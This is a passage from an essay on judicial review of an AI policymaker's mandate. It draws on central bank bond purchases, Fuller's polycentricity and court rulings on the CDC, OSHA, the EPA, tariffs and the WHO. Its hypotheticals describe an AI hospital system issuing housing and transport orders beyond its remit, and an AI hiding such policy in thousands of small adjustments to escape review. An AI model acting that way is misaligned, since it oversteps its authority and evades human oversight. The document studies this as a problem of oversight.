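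The system might not need the extra powers if another body held them. Suppose it controls only the purchases, while a housing regulator sets mortgage limits and the finance ministry controls the fiscal measure. The system buys 2 units. The regulator sees house prices rise by 4 and tightens mortgage limits by 4 units, which lowers inflation by 0.4, so the system buys another 0.8 units and the regulator responds again. The steps get smaller each time, and the three bodies end up with the same package as before, without any of them using another's tool. But the regulator may not want to cancel the whole rise in house prices, because it may think they were too low. Much of the reason for having a separate regulator is that it can disagree in this way, which it can't do if one system sets all three tools.

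The fiscal measure is the easiest of the three to leave with someone else, because it affects only the government's interest costs. The finance ministry can set it last without anyone else having to adjust. Mortgage limits and bond purchases each affect both inflation and house prices, so whoever controls one has to keep watching the other. Legislators who want a mandate boundary that will hold could look for zeros in the grid, which mark where a measure has no effect on an outcome.

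A mandate may also allow a less harmful tool. Imagine that the system could lend cheaply to banks that lend on to businesses, and that each unit of this lending raised inflation by 0.5 and house prices by 0.5 but left public interest costs unchanged. Two units would raise inflation by 1 and house prices by 1, whereas bond purchases would raise house prices by 4 for the same inflation. House prices would still rise, but a court applying the least-impact rule that Nicolaides suggested could ask why the system had not used the loans.

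"No net side effect" also depends on how the law divides the world into areas. In the three-tool package, house prices end where they began, but a couple who can no longer get a mortgage are worse off. If a court treats access to mortgages as a separate area, the grid gains a fourth row, and the system needs a fourth tool to cancel the package's side effect there. Real policy probably has more areas than any government has tools, so a system that tried to offset every side effect would never finish and could always find a reason to ask for more powers.

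### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows the true numbers in B, and offsetting depends on them more than ordinary policy does. Suppose the system believes that one unit of mortgage limits lowers house prices by 1, when the true figure is 0.3. Its package then raises house prices by 4.67. That is worse than the rise of 4 it would have caused by buying bonds and ignoring housing, because it bought extra bonds expecting to cancel their effects.

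A mistake about how much mortgage limits lower inflation could ruin the main task. If each unit lowers inflation by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the package raises inflation by only a third as much as the system intended. At 0.25, no package would work, because mortgage limits would affect inflation and house prices just as bond purchases do, but in reverse and at half strength. The two would no longer be independent tools. So a court should be wary of a system's promise that side effects will cancel out, even if the system sincerely expects them to.

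The model is also linear, so doubling the purchases always doubles the effect. But in real markets, an early purchase might calm a panic, while a later one of the same size might do little except raise house prices. The figures for a small programme may therefore be useless for a large one, and a court could not assume that a programme ten times the size of an approved one has the same character.

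People also react to policy and to what they expect it to be. In the model, zero purchases have zero effect, but OMT calmed the markets without a single purchase. Home buyers who face mortgage limits may find lenders that the limits do not cover, and the more who did, the closer the −1 in the grid would move toward zero. If millions of people were trying to anticipate an AI ruler, their reactions would keep changing the numbers it was working from.

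All three omissions make offsetting less reliable than calculated, and none is a reason to think side effects are rarer than in the model.

### Fuller's spider web

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that effects of this kind put some problems beyond what courts can resolve. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) compared such problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand spreads tension throughout. Doubling the pull creates a different pattern of tensions rather than simply doubling each one, especially if a weak strand snaps. He called these problems polycentric, or "many centered", an idea he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

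He argues that a court gives people the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has to take them seriously, and that a task is unsuitable for a court if it would make that chance meaningless. One of his examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum should have the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so its lawyers have no single issue to argue about.

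Fuller gave another example that is closer to monetary policy, a socialist state in which courts set all wages and prices. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the demand for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, each with further consequences. The number of people affected is one difficulty. Fuller thought a deeper one was that a rise of three cents would affect different people from a rise of four, so the court could not settle who ought to be heard until it had more or less decided the case.

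The three-tool package has the same structure. Suppose a home buyer sues after being refused a mortgage, and a judge strikes down only the mortgage limits. With purchases still at 3.33 units, inflation rises by 1.67 instead of 1, and house prices rise by 6.67. The buyer is allowed to borrow again but must pay more for a house, and tenants and savers who weren't part of the case bear the rest of the cost.

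Fuller thought that contract and direction by a manager were the only suitable ways to solve sufficiently polycentric problems. A central bank is a manager in this sense, and an AI policymaker would be too. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep judges from setting the interest rate themselves. In scope review, however, judges decide only whether the manager acted within its mandate, which can be a simple question even when the manager's own problem is complex.

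### How courts handle polycentric disputes

The usual reply to Fuller is that the polycentric disputes he described make up most of public law. Allison (1994), in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication*, argued that such disputes are more common than Fuller and his followers recognised, at least in administration. Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, adds that they are also common in tax law and private law, although people tend to raise the objection only against rights such as the right to a clean environment. In a system of binding precedent, nearly every leading case affects people who had no chance to influence it. Legislatures and markets also have unintended effects on people who had no say, so if polycentricity disqualified courts, it would disqualify every other decision-maker too.

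Theil's best example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the American school segregation case. Formally it concerned the enrolment of particular children, but it affected every state law that required segregated public schools. Hardly anyone now thinks the judges should have left the matter to legislatures, many of which were elected while Black citizens were kept off the voter register.

Fuller had already conceded part of this. He wrote that almost every case has hidden polycentric elements, and that the difficulty is knowing when they are so dominant that a court has reached its limits. His example was a railway that a court finds negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling implies underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity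 and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, reads the point about degree as Fuller's real position and concludes that courts can engage cautiously with such disputes, for instance by relying on negotiation between the parties.

King, in *Judging Social Rights*, likewise treats polycentricity as one of four principles of judicial restraint, not a bar to review. British judges still use the idea in roughly that way. *Monitoring the Judiciary* (McCormick 2026) lists "administrative domino effects" among the grounds on which they defer to the executive.

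Courts regularly decide polycentric disputes, but this does not prove that they decide them well. Mbazira's *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* discusses South African cases that give a better idea of how they manage. In one, Mr Soobramoney, who had chronic kidney failure, sought dialysis at a public hospital. Treatment twice a week cost about 60,000 rand a year per patient, and the Constitutional Court reasoned that if he won, the state would have to offer it to everyone in his position, at great cost to the rest of the health budget. It upheld the hospital's rule of keeping its machines for patients who could recover. In *Grootboom*, a housing case, the same court declined to define a minimum entitlement to housing because some people needed land, others a house and others a loan, and it lacked the information to set a common standard.

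In both cases, the judges recognised that many decisions depended on one another and avoided redesigning the whole system. In *Treatment Action Campaign* they again described courts as ill suited to making orders with many social and economic consequences, but they still ordered the government to stop restricting a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies. They could do so without drawing up a health budget because the complaint was about a specific restriction on one drug.

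Mbazira concludes that all constitutional litigation is polycentric to some extent. That seems right, but it makes the differences of degree more important. Henderson's *A Process Perspective on Judicial Review* (2014) offers the most useful account of where those differences come from. His example is a car's fuel tank. Its best size depends on the car's fuel consumption, weight, space and safety, and a bigger tank changes several of those in turn. A court deciding whether the tank was "reasonable" would have to think through much the same problem as the engineer. Answering only yes or no makes this somewhat easier, but most of the difficulty remains.

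If a rule fixes the tank's maximum size in advance, the court only has to measure the tank. Henderson argues more generally that specific rules break a polycentric problem into separate questions, which the parties can argue about and a judge can answer in order. Whoever writes the rule still has to solve the hard problem. Henderson also thinks it helps when a court compares the actual design with a particular alternative the challenger proposes. Comparing bond purchases with cheap loans to banks would be an example.

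Under the instrument test, a court checks whether the system set mortgage limits and whether the law allows it to. The answer doesn't depend on how far the effects spread. The German Constitutional Court wanted the ECB to weigh all the side effects of a bond programme against its monetary benefit, which is much harder to judge. It would be harder still with a system that used many tools at once, because a court couldn't assess the effects of one measure in a package separately from the others.

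### What is left of the sceptical claim

Side effects are almost unavoidable for any system that has fewer tools than areas it affects. But a side effect crosses a mandate line only if the law draws a line there, and the EU Court declined to draw one for the ECB. The strong claim that every effective action must exceed the mandate is therefore false. Its supporters have shown that actions have side effects, but they assume that every side effect is a breach.

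A narrower claim is true. An AI policymaker generally cannot achieve its goal, leave every other area unchanged and use only a short set of tools, so legislators have to give up one of the three. With central banks, they have mostly accepted side effects in exchange for a short set of tools, and other public bodies can choose whether to respond to those effects. Legislators could do the same with an AI policymaker, provided they actually limit its tools.

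For an AI ruler with broad powers, the sceptics are mostly right. It could offset many of its side effects by lawful means, so it would rarely fail the instrument test, and the effects test might show very little. With bond purchases alone, a housing regulator can see the +4 effect on house prices and respond to it. With all three tools, house prices do not move, and the regulator may have nothing left to decide.

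## Tests other courts use when a power touches everything

Decisions about public health, workplace safety, energy and trade, like those of central banks, affect everything else. Courts in the United States, Canada and The Hague have had to decide where power over these areas ends, and in the best-known cases they ruled against the body under review. They have asked how closely an act is linked to its goal, how large its consequences are, what kind of act it mainly is, and whether it is another body's job.

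To see how the tests differ, suppose a legislature tells an AI policymaker to cut hospital waiting times and lets it take any measure "necessary" to do so. The AI starts with operating schedules, then finds that much of the delay begins outside the hospitals, and issues three orders. The flats order reserves vacant public flats for patients who are well enough to leave hospital but have no suitable home to go to. The bus order reroutes city buses past hospitals, because patients who can't get there miss their appointments. The damp order makes every landlord in the country repair damp homes, because damp contributes to lung disease, which fills hospital beds. Assume that all three orders shorten waiting times. A court must still decide whether the AI's mandate allows them.

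### How close the link is

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with certain kinds of federal support. The ban expired in July 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, replaced it with a wider one, backed by criminal penalties. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules it judges necessary to stop diseases spreading between states. The law gives examples, including fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and then adds "other measures". Associations of estate agents and property managers sued.

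In the US Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the majority asked whether an eviction ban issued by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was the kind of measure Congress had authorised. The measures listed in the statute, such as fumigation, act on the disease itself. The ban was meant to prevent infection indirectly, since without it some evicted tenants would move to another state and some of those would be infected. The majority called this a "downstream connection" and thought it too different from fumigation. It also asked whether the CDC's reading of the law would let the agency order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free internet for people working from home.

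The ruling ended the ban, over three dissents. Formally, the justices only lifted a stay, an order that had suspended a lower court's judgment. They did not decide the merits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC’s Eviction Moratorium* points out, but they wrote that it was difficult to imagine the challengers losing.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the law plainly covered eviction bans that were needed to stop a disease. Nobody disputed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more, and health officials had stopped landlords from removing influenza patients in 1920. He also cited research that linked more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state eviction bans. If those figures are roughly right, the ban probably did more against COVID-19 than any amount of fumigation, so how directly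 a measure works is a poor guide to how much it achieves.

Less than five months later, the Supreme Court decided a case with a shorter causal chain, *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 staff to make sure that workers either were vaccinated or took weekly tests and wore masks. The rule applied to about 84 million workers, and vaccinating and testing them reduces infection at work. But the majority objected that OSHA's founding law covers "occupational" hazards, and this danger was not particular to work, since people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. The majority said OSHA could still make rules for laboratories that handle the virus, or for unusually cramped workplaces. It also objected to a side effect of the rule, that a worker cannot undo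 a vaccination at the end of the day.

The three dissenters replied that the law covers hazards at work whether or not they also exist elsewhere. OSHA has long regulated fire, faulty wiring and noise, which also occur outside workplaces. Workers also have little control over whom they spend the day with, and OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of outbreaks at work. The dissenters' reading fits the law's wording better. But the majority had reason to look for a further limit, because almost every danger in life also exists at work, and OSHA could otherwise become a general health authority for anyone with a job.

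The two versions of the link test give different results for the hospital system. If a court counts steps, the flats order has the most direct link, because a bed becomes free on the day the patient moves out. The damp order has the least direct link, since only some tenants of damp homes fall ill and only some of those need a hospital bed. But repairing damp might shorten waits more in the long run, and reserving every vacant flat would be hard on families who had been on the housing list for years. If a court instead asks whether the problem is particular to hospitals, as in the OSHA case, the bus order probably fails because bad bus routes also make people late for work and school, but a shuttle between the railway station and the hospital would pass.

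The justices could follow the CDC's causal chain by common sense, but a court might not be able to follow the hospital system's that way. The system might also come to favour measures with short chains because courts approve them, even when a measure with a longer chain would do less harm.

### How large the consequences are

In both COVID-19 cases, the majority also relied on what lawyers call the major questions doctrine, the rule that Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major significance. According to the Cato Institute article *West Virginia v. EPA*, a majority opinion first used that name in 2022, when the court reviewed a climate rule.

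The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for existing power plants, based on the "best system of emission reduction". Before 2015, it had always set these limits by looking at how a plant could run more cleanly. Its Clean Power Plan counted a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as a "system", and set limits that no existing coal plant could meet without taking part in that shift. The EPA projected that coal could fall from 38 percent of US electricity in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

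In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress had not given the EPA the power to restructure electricity generation. They found the word "system" in the law too vague to support so large a power. The majority also noted that the EPA had used this part of the law only a handful of times, that it admitted electricity transmission was outside its traditional expertise, and that Congress had considered and rejected a similar carbon programme several times.

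Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress had written the provision broadly, with "no ifs, ands, or buts", and that the EPA was acting within its traditional role. Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted these words against her in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), though both voted against President Donald Trump's tariffs. Trump had used a 1977 emergency law to tax imports from every trading partner at 10 percent or more, exempting some goods. The law lets a president "regulate" imports of foreign property after declaring an emergency, but it never mentions tariffs. The government told the court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and could support trade deals worth $15 trillion. It had collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

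The court held by six votes to three that the law did not authorise tariffs, but the justices divided in an unusual way over the doctrine:

| Justices | On the tariffs | On the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, and Congress had not spoken clearly |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same result |
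| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Satisfied, and in any case does not apply to foreign affairs |

The six justices who were willing to use the doctrine therefore split evenly over its largest case yet. Even the three who applied it disagreed about what it is. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as part of reading a law in context, with some common sense about what legislatures usually delegate. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress from officials who want more power. The Regulatory Review wrote that the ruling left the doctrine looking "more tenuous".

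All six justices in the majority agreed on an argument about which tools the 1977 law provides. The law combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction. Kagan calculated that this makes 99 possible actions, and that none of them, apart from the disputed one, raises revenue. The government could not name any law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The justices could apply this instrument test without knowing what tariffs do to prices or employment. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the court claimed "no special competence" in economics.

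Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that on this reading a president could block every import from China but could not put a one-dollar tariff on any of them. He was right about the result, because a test of tools doesn't measure how much harm each tool does. Under an effects test, the one-dollar tariff would surely have fared better than the ban. Roberts replied that a tax differs in kind from a ban, and that the constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. His reply depends on who is supposed to hold the power, which a judge can look up.

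Kavanaugh also set out four factors from the court's earlier cases: whether an agency is using an old law for a new problem, how officials have read the law in the past, whether the action matches the agency's mission and expertise, and how obscure the wording is. He argued that all four favoured the tariffs, since President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971 and the government had defended it in court under the same wording in an earlier law. He compared the case with *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the court let the government require health care workers to be vaccinated under a general power to set safety requirements for health care facilities. That rule affected millions of people and the law did not mention vaccines, but the department that issued the rule regularly set safety rules for such workplaces.

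Some of these factors would be less useful for judging the hospital system. A new AI body has no past practice to compare with its present conduct, so everything it does is novel. Expertise would also stop being a useful sign of whether it had exceeded its mandate, because the hospital system might have more expertise in housing than the housing ministry, whereas the EPA admitted knowing little about electricity transmission. The judge would have to rely on the mission and the wording, and the word "necessary" doesn't settle much.

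Only the damp order is obviously large, because it affects every landlord in the country. But the justices also considered the size of the power an agency was claiming, as they did when they asked the CDC about groceries. If "necessary" covers bus routes because missed appointments lengthen waits, it also covers diets, working hours and the sale of alcohol, all of which affect who ends up in hospital. A court could reject the small bus order because the only argument for it would also justify controlling all of these. This approach is useful with an AI policymaker, which could issue thousands of orders that each looked minor.

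The doctrine has an awkward result in emergencies. The OSHA dissenters observed that the vaccine-or-test rule was far-reaching because the pandemic was, and that a body charged with handling a huge problem will usually need to take huge measures. Roberts answered in the tariff case that emergencies are also a convenient excuse for taking power. Both points are true, and a judge can't tell from a measure's size whether the emergency requires it or is an excuse for it.

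### What kind of act it mainly is

Canada's constitution of 1867 lists the subjects that belong to the federal Parliament and those that belong to the provinces. Many laws affect subjects on both lists. Canadian courts therefore examine a law's purpose and effects to identify its "pith and substance", meaning its dominant character, and then see which list covers that. If the dominant character falls under the list of the legislature that enacted the law, incidental effects on subjects from the other list do not invalidate it, even when they matter a great deal in practice.

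This resembles the EU Court's rule on indirect effects, but Canadian judges have been less ready to accept an official statement of purpose. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a Nova Scotia law that allowed abortions and some other procedures only in hospitals. The province said it wanted to prevent a two-tier system of private health care. The judges looked at the legislative debates and at when the law was made, which was after news that Dr Henry Morgentaler planned to open an abortion clinic in Halifax. They concluded unanimously that the law was really an attempt to suppress such clinics as a social evil. That made it criminal law, which only the federal Parliament can pass.

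The 2023 *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* was harder, because the two sides disagreed about how broadly to read the word "effects". The constitution assigns the environment to neither level of government. A 2019 federal law set up reviews of large projects such as mines and dams, many of which the provinces would normally regulate. It tied the reviews to "effects within federal jurisdiction", which included harm to fish and migratory birds, consequences for Indigenous peoples, and environmental changes in another province. Alberta objected that almost any big project has such effects, so the federal government could decide whether the provinces' own projects went ahead.

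The Supreme Court of Canada agreed, by five votes to two, that the main part of the scheme was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, gave two reasons. First, federal effects helped bring a project into the scheme but did not drive the decision about it. Officials decided whether the project was in the public interest and could weigh matters such as its overall contribution to sustainability, so in substance the law regulated the projects themselves. Second, the definition of federal effects was too broad because it included changes that Parliament had no power to regulate. The court upheld a separate part of the law that dealt with projects on federal land or with federal funding.

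Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Mahmud Jamal would have upheld the whole law. They thought a court should presume officials will use their discretion within constitutional limits, and should strike down individual decisions that exceed those limits. Parliament narrowed the law in 2024, partly by limiting it to adverse changes that are more than negligible.

Wagner's distinction between what brings a project into the scheme and what determines whether it is approved would be very useful with an AI policymaker. Suppose the hospital system may intervene in any housing development that affects admissions, and then approves or rejects developments after weighing rents, jobs and the look of the street. Waiting times would be its ground for intervening, but it would be making housing policy. A judge could ask what would have to change for the system to decide differently. If the effect on waiting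 times could double without changing any decision, the system is probably not basing its decisions on waiting times.

The flats order would probably pass. It selects people because they are occupying hospital beds, its size depends on their number, and the loss to other families is incidental, though serious. The damp order looks like housing law, because it sets a standard for buildings and most of the tenants who benefit would never have gone to hospital. A lawyer for the system could still call it a measure against lung disease. The test has no firm rule for choosing between these descriptions, and the choice decides the case. The Canadian majority and dissent disagreed about what the same statute mainly did.

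Canadian judges can also classify a federal law that fails the test as a law about property or local works, subjects the constitution expressly gives to the provinces. If a legislature gave the hospital system a goal without saying who controls housing and transport, a judge could conclude that the damp order was mainly about housing and still have no rule that forbids it.

### Whose job it is

In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. UN agencies may ask the court only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. In July 1996 the judges voted eleven to three not to answer.

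The International Court of Justice declined to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The judges accepted that the weapons would do terrible damage to health, and that the WHO could study that damage, prepare for it and try to prevent it. But none of this work depends on whether an attack was lawful, since the injured need the same care either way. The judges also held that an international agency, unlike a state, has only the powers its member states give it, and that questions about the use of force and disarmament belonged to other parts of the UN. On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.

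Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so a health organisation could help only by preventing one, and the law was part of prevention. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen made a narrower point that is harder to answer. The WHO had asked partly about its members' duties under its own constitution, and an agency ought to be able to ask what its founding treaty requires.

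The court's approach does allow some overlap. In 1926 its predecessor considered the powers of the International Labour Organization, which exists to protect workers, after a dispute over a ban on night work in bakeries. The ban also applied to owners who did their own baking. The judges held that the organisation could propose rules that incidentally regulated an employer's own work if this was necessary to protect employees.

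The flats order has the closest link to waiting times of the three, but it fails this test if a housing authority already decides who gets public flats. The hospital system could tell the housing authority how many beds the shortage of flats was blocking, and ask for some. It could open a ward for people waiting to go home. It could also run its own shuttles, and its rules for hospital bus stops might bind other operators who used them, much as the bakery ban bound owners. But it would not be entitled to make housing policy just because that policy affected it.

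That rule is clear, but it may leave each body treating its own part of a problem that neither can solve alone. The housing authority, for instance, may have no reason to care about hospital beds. If the legislature wanted the hospital system to deal with the whole problem, then under the WHO ruling it would have to give the system those wider powers openly.

### What a judge needs to know, and how each test goes wrong

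| Test | What the judge must know | What it may wrongly block | What it may wrongly allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of link | How the act produces its result, step by step | Prevention that works through a long chain | Harmful acts with a short chain |
| Size of consequences | Roughly how much the act, and the power behind it, could change | Large responses to large problems | Small acts outside the mandate |
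| Dominant character | What the act is for and what determines its content | Acts that serve two areas about equally | Acts with a genuine main purpose and severe side effects |
| Specialised function | Which body has which job | Prevention that no other body will undertake | Acts in areas that belong to nobody |

The tests differ in how far a judge has to rely on the body under review. A court tracing a link may need the hospital system's own model of what causes delays. A court looking for the dominant character of an order needs to know why the system issued it, and the system may be the main source for that too. Size is easier to judge because a rough figure is enough. In the tariff case, Roberts used the government's own claims about the trillions at stake. The specialised function test requires the least reliance, since a judge can mostly apply it by reading the laws that set up the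 various bodies. It is the only one of the four tests that would be no harder to apply to a very capable system than to a simple one.

One mistake may also be harder to correct than the other. If a court wrongly blocks an act, the legislature can authorise it. The justices told the CDC that Congress could pass an eviction ban, as it had once before. If a court wrongly allows an act, taking the power back may be harder. Roberts noted that Congress could end the tariff emergency only with a majority large enough to override the president's veto. Kavanaugh thought this exaggerated, because Congress can also refuse to fund what a president does. Even so, the difference is a reason to prefer tests that block too much, at least where the legislature can act in time. Breyer's dissent illustrates the danger when it can't, since 150,000 people a day were catching COVID-19 when the eviction ban ended.

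### Why these bodies could lose

As with central banks, courts still reviewed whether these bodies had exceeded their powers, despite the wide effects of their actions. The rulings are open to criticism, especially the American ones, which depended on disputed readings. Some justices accepted one broad phrase as sufficient authority but rejected another when a different president relied on it. Gorsuch accused both Kagan's side and Kavanaugh's of some version of this inconsistency.

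In each case the judges could compare the action with a text more specific than a goal. The CDC's statute listed examples, OSHA's included the word "occupational", and the president's contained nine verbs, none of which was "tax". If Congress had told the CDC only to protect public health by whatever means it thought best, the judges could not have compared its action with fumigation. The ECB mostly fared better because its list of powers included buying bonds.

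Somebody else also always had a claim to the power. Congress sets taxes, American states regulate landlords and tenants, Canadian provinces regulate mines, and the UN has other organs for questions of war. This let judges rule against a body without deciding how much disease, pollution or unemployment was acceptable. In the OSHA case, the majority declined to weigh the 6,500 lives the government expected to save against billions of dollars in costs, and said that choice belonged to elected representatives. Having a rival claimant also meant somebody was ready to sue. Alberta took the federal law to court, and twelve American states joined the tariff challenge.

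The judges also had a single act in front of them, as in the South African case about the HIV drug, and could reject it without designing a replacement. The flats, bus and damp orders are separate acts too, so a court could strike down one and leave the others. A court would have much more trouble if the hospital system issued no orders on housing, and instead adjusted thousands of discharge dates, grants and appointment times until landlords and bus companies acted as such orders would have required.

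## How well side effects can be measured

A court that applies an effects test needs evidence of the effects. A rough figure was enough in the American tariff case, but the German Constitutional Court required more when it told the ECB to weigh the harm to savers and house buyers against the benefit for inflation. Economists have spent about a decade estimating both the harm and the benefit, and their results are a fair guide to how much judges might know about the side effects of an AI policymaker.

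### What the bond purchases did

Nobody can observe the euro area as it would have been without the purchases, so economists estimate what would have happened. An event study measures how far market prices move just after an announcement. A vector autoregression is a set of equations that links each economic series to its own past values and those of the others. Researchers fit it to past data and trace what follows a sudden change in one series. Other models start from theory and simulate an economy of households, firms and banks.

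Government borrowing costs are the easiest side effect to measure, because bond prices react almost at once. *Quantitative easing did not increase inequality in the euro area* (Lenza and Slacalek, 2019) cites an estimate that ten-year government bond yields fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points when the ECB first announced its asset purchase programme in January 2015. On €100 billion of new ten-year debt, a fall of that size saves governments €300 million to €500 million a year. The effect of another announcement may be different. Schnabel, speaking as a member of the ECB's Executive Board in *The benefits and costs of asset purchases* (2024), said the effect on long-term yields was up to 40 percent smaller outside a crisis.

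Inflation comes much later in the chain. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) covers 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE), the usual name for bond buying on this scale, and similar measures in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, purchases worth 1 percent of annual GDP raised the price level by 0.19 percent and output by 0.24 percent at the peak. A few studies found very large effects, so the medians were lower, at 0.11 and 0.16 percent. About 40 percent of the peak effect had worn off by the end of the period each study covered.

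For the euro area alone, *The dynamic effects of the ECB's asset purchases* uses surveys, taken just before each ECB announcement, of how much people expected the bank to buy. It treats only the difference between the expected and announced purchases as a cause. An unexpected increase worth 1 percent of GDP raised industrial production by at most 0.15 percent. Economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel found in *The effectiveness of the European Central Bank’s Asset Purchase Programme* that the programme's expansion in March 2016 had no visible effect on any variable. But they conceded that nobody knew where inflation would have been without the purchases, so the purchases could have worked even while inflation stayed low.

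The evidence on house prices is weaker. Schnabel notes that euro area house prices rose by nearly 50 percent between the start of large-scale purchases in 2015 and their peak in 2022. She does not attribute the whole rise to the ECB, and cites International Monetary Fund research suggesting that falling yields may have contributed, especially in major cities. Lenza and Slacalek estimate that a single shock about the size of the first announcement raised median household wealth by around 1 percent within a year in most groups, chiefly through house prices. Because that estimate covers one year and one announcement rather than the whole programme over seven years, the ECB could have contributed a few points of the 50 percent rise or a great deal more.

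Effects on inequality take two stages to estimate. Lenza and Slacalek, who both worked at the ECB, first used a vector autoregression for France, Germany, Italy and Spain to estimate what happens when long-term interest rates fall by 0.3 percentage points relative to short-term ones. They then distributed the results across individual households in a survey, based on their jobs, ages, education and assets. After a year, unemployment was 0.7 percentage points lower overall, but more than 2 points lower in the poorest fifth of households. Average income rose by about 3 percent in that fifth and by about 0.5 percent in the others. The Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one household has all of it, fell from 43.1 to 42.9.

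They also found that median wealth rose by 2.5 percent in the poorest fifth and by about 1 percent elsewhere, and concluded that wealth inequality had fallen by a negligible amount. *Effects of the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy on Real and Financial Wealth*, by De Luigi, Feldkircher and colleagues, used much the same approach for ten euro countries and found that the answer depends on the indicator. With one indicator, inequality rose in most of the countries. For example, a household with €10,000 that gains 2.5 percent is €250 better off, and a household with €1 million that gains 1 percent is €10,000 better off, so the ratio between them narrows while the gap in euros widens. A judge would have to choose an indicator before the evidence could show whether inequality had risen.

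The estimates are less reliable for effects further removed from the ECB's own trades. The harms that most worried the German judges, to savers and people looking for a home, are many steps removed from those trades.

Side effects also come late. Altavilla, Lemke and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the efficacy, efficiency and potential side effects*, a report by central bank staff using data up to January 2021, judged that side effects had been "generally contained so far", though likely to grow if the ECB used such measures heavily for a long time. Kiel Institute's *The ECB's Asset Purchase Programmes* (2020) had already warned of substantial side effects from sustained large purchases. When interest rates rose sharply after the pandemic, central banks made losses on their bonds that Schnabel describes as substantial costs for taxpayers. Even the most honest assessment the ECB could have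 written for the German court in 2020 could have listed those losses only as a risk.

Estimates of past side effects are also poor forecasts of future ones. Schnabel explains that the ECB's purchases from 2015 to 2018 raised lending only moderately because governments were cutting deficits and banks were rebuilding their capital. During the pandemic, governments were spending freely and banks were sound, and credit grew quickly. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, said in 2025 that the bank would look at scenario analysis before launching new schemes, Khaleej Times reported. That is sensible, but the bank would write the scenarios itself.

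### Evidence from the body under review

Much of the evidence above comes from people employed by central banks. Fabo and colleagues examined whether that matters. They likened central banks that evaluate their own policies to drug companies that test their own drugs. Of the 116 researchers who wrote the 54 studies they reviewed, about 60 percent worked mainly for central banks.

All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, while half of the academic papers did. For purchases worth 1 percent of GDP, the estimated peak effect on output was about 0.15 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bankers than in papers with no central bankers. The average across all the papers was 0.24 points. For the price level, the gap was 0.20 points, slightly more than the average effect on prices. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in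 their abstracts. The two groups preferred different kinds of model, but the gap remained when Fabo and colleagues allowed for that.

Fabo and colleagues also looked at careers. In 33 cases, a central bank author stayed in central banking and had a job change recorded within five years of a paper. Nineteen were promotions, four were demotions and ten left the author's rank unchanged. An estimated effect on output that was one standard deviation larger was associated with about half a rank of extra advancement, such as half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. Estimates for inflation had no such link with promotion. The sample is small, and the researchers accept that the link may not be causal. People who believe in policy intervention may prefer to work for central banks, and academics also have a reason to look for striking results, because these are easier to publish.

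The Bundesbank's leaders publicly opposed the ECB's purchases. Compared with academics, its researchers found a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points smaller, while researchers at other euro area central banks found one 0.44 points larger. If this pattern is real, results depend on management's opinion rather than on whether the researchers work at a central bank. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. Managers do have the opportunity to influence results, according to a survey of research heads that 24 of 54 central banks answered. At 38 percent of the banks that answered, managers reviewed every paper before its release, and at another 21 percent they often did.

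Weale and Wieladek, in *Fifty shades of QE revisited*, objected that a handful of extreme estimates, all from central bank papers, produced the gap. When they used statistical methods that give extreme values less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, but the finding about language still held. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied, in a paper also called *Fifty shades of QE*, that the extreme estimates came from respectable and much-cited papers, which central bankers had used in speeches to defend their policies. They found a positive gap across the whole range of estimates, although it was mostly not significant.

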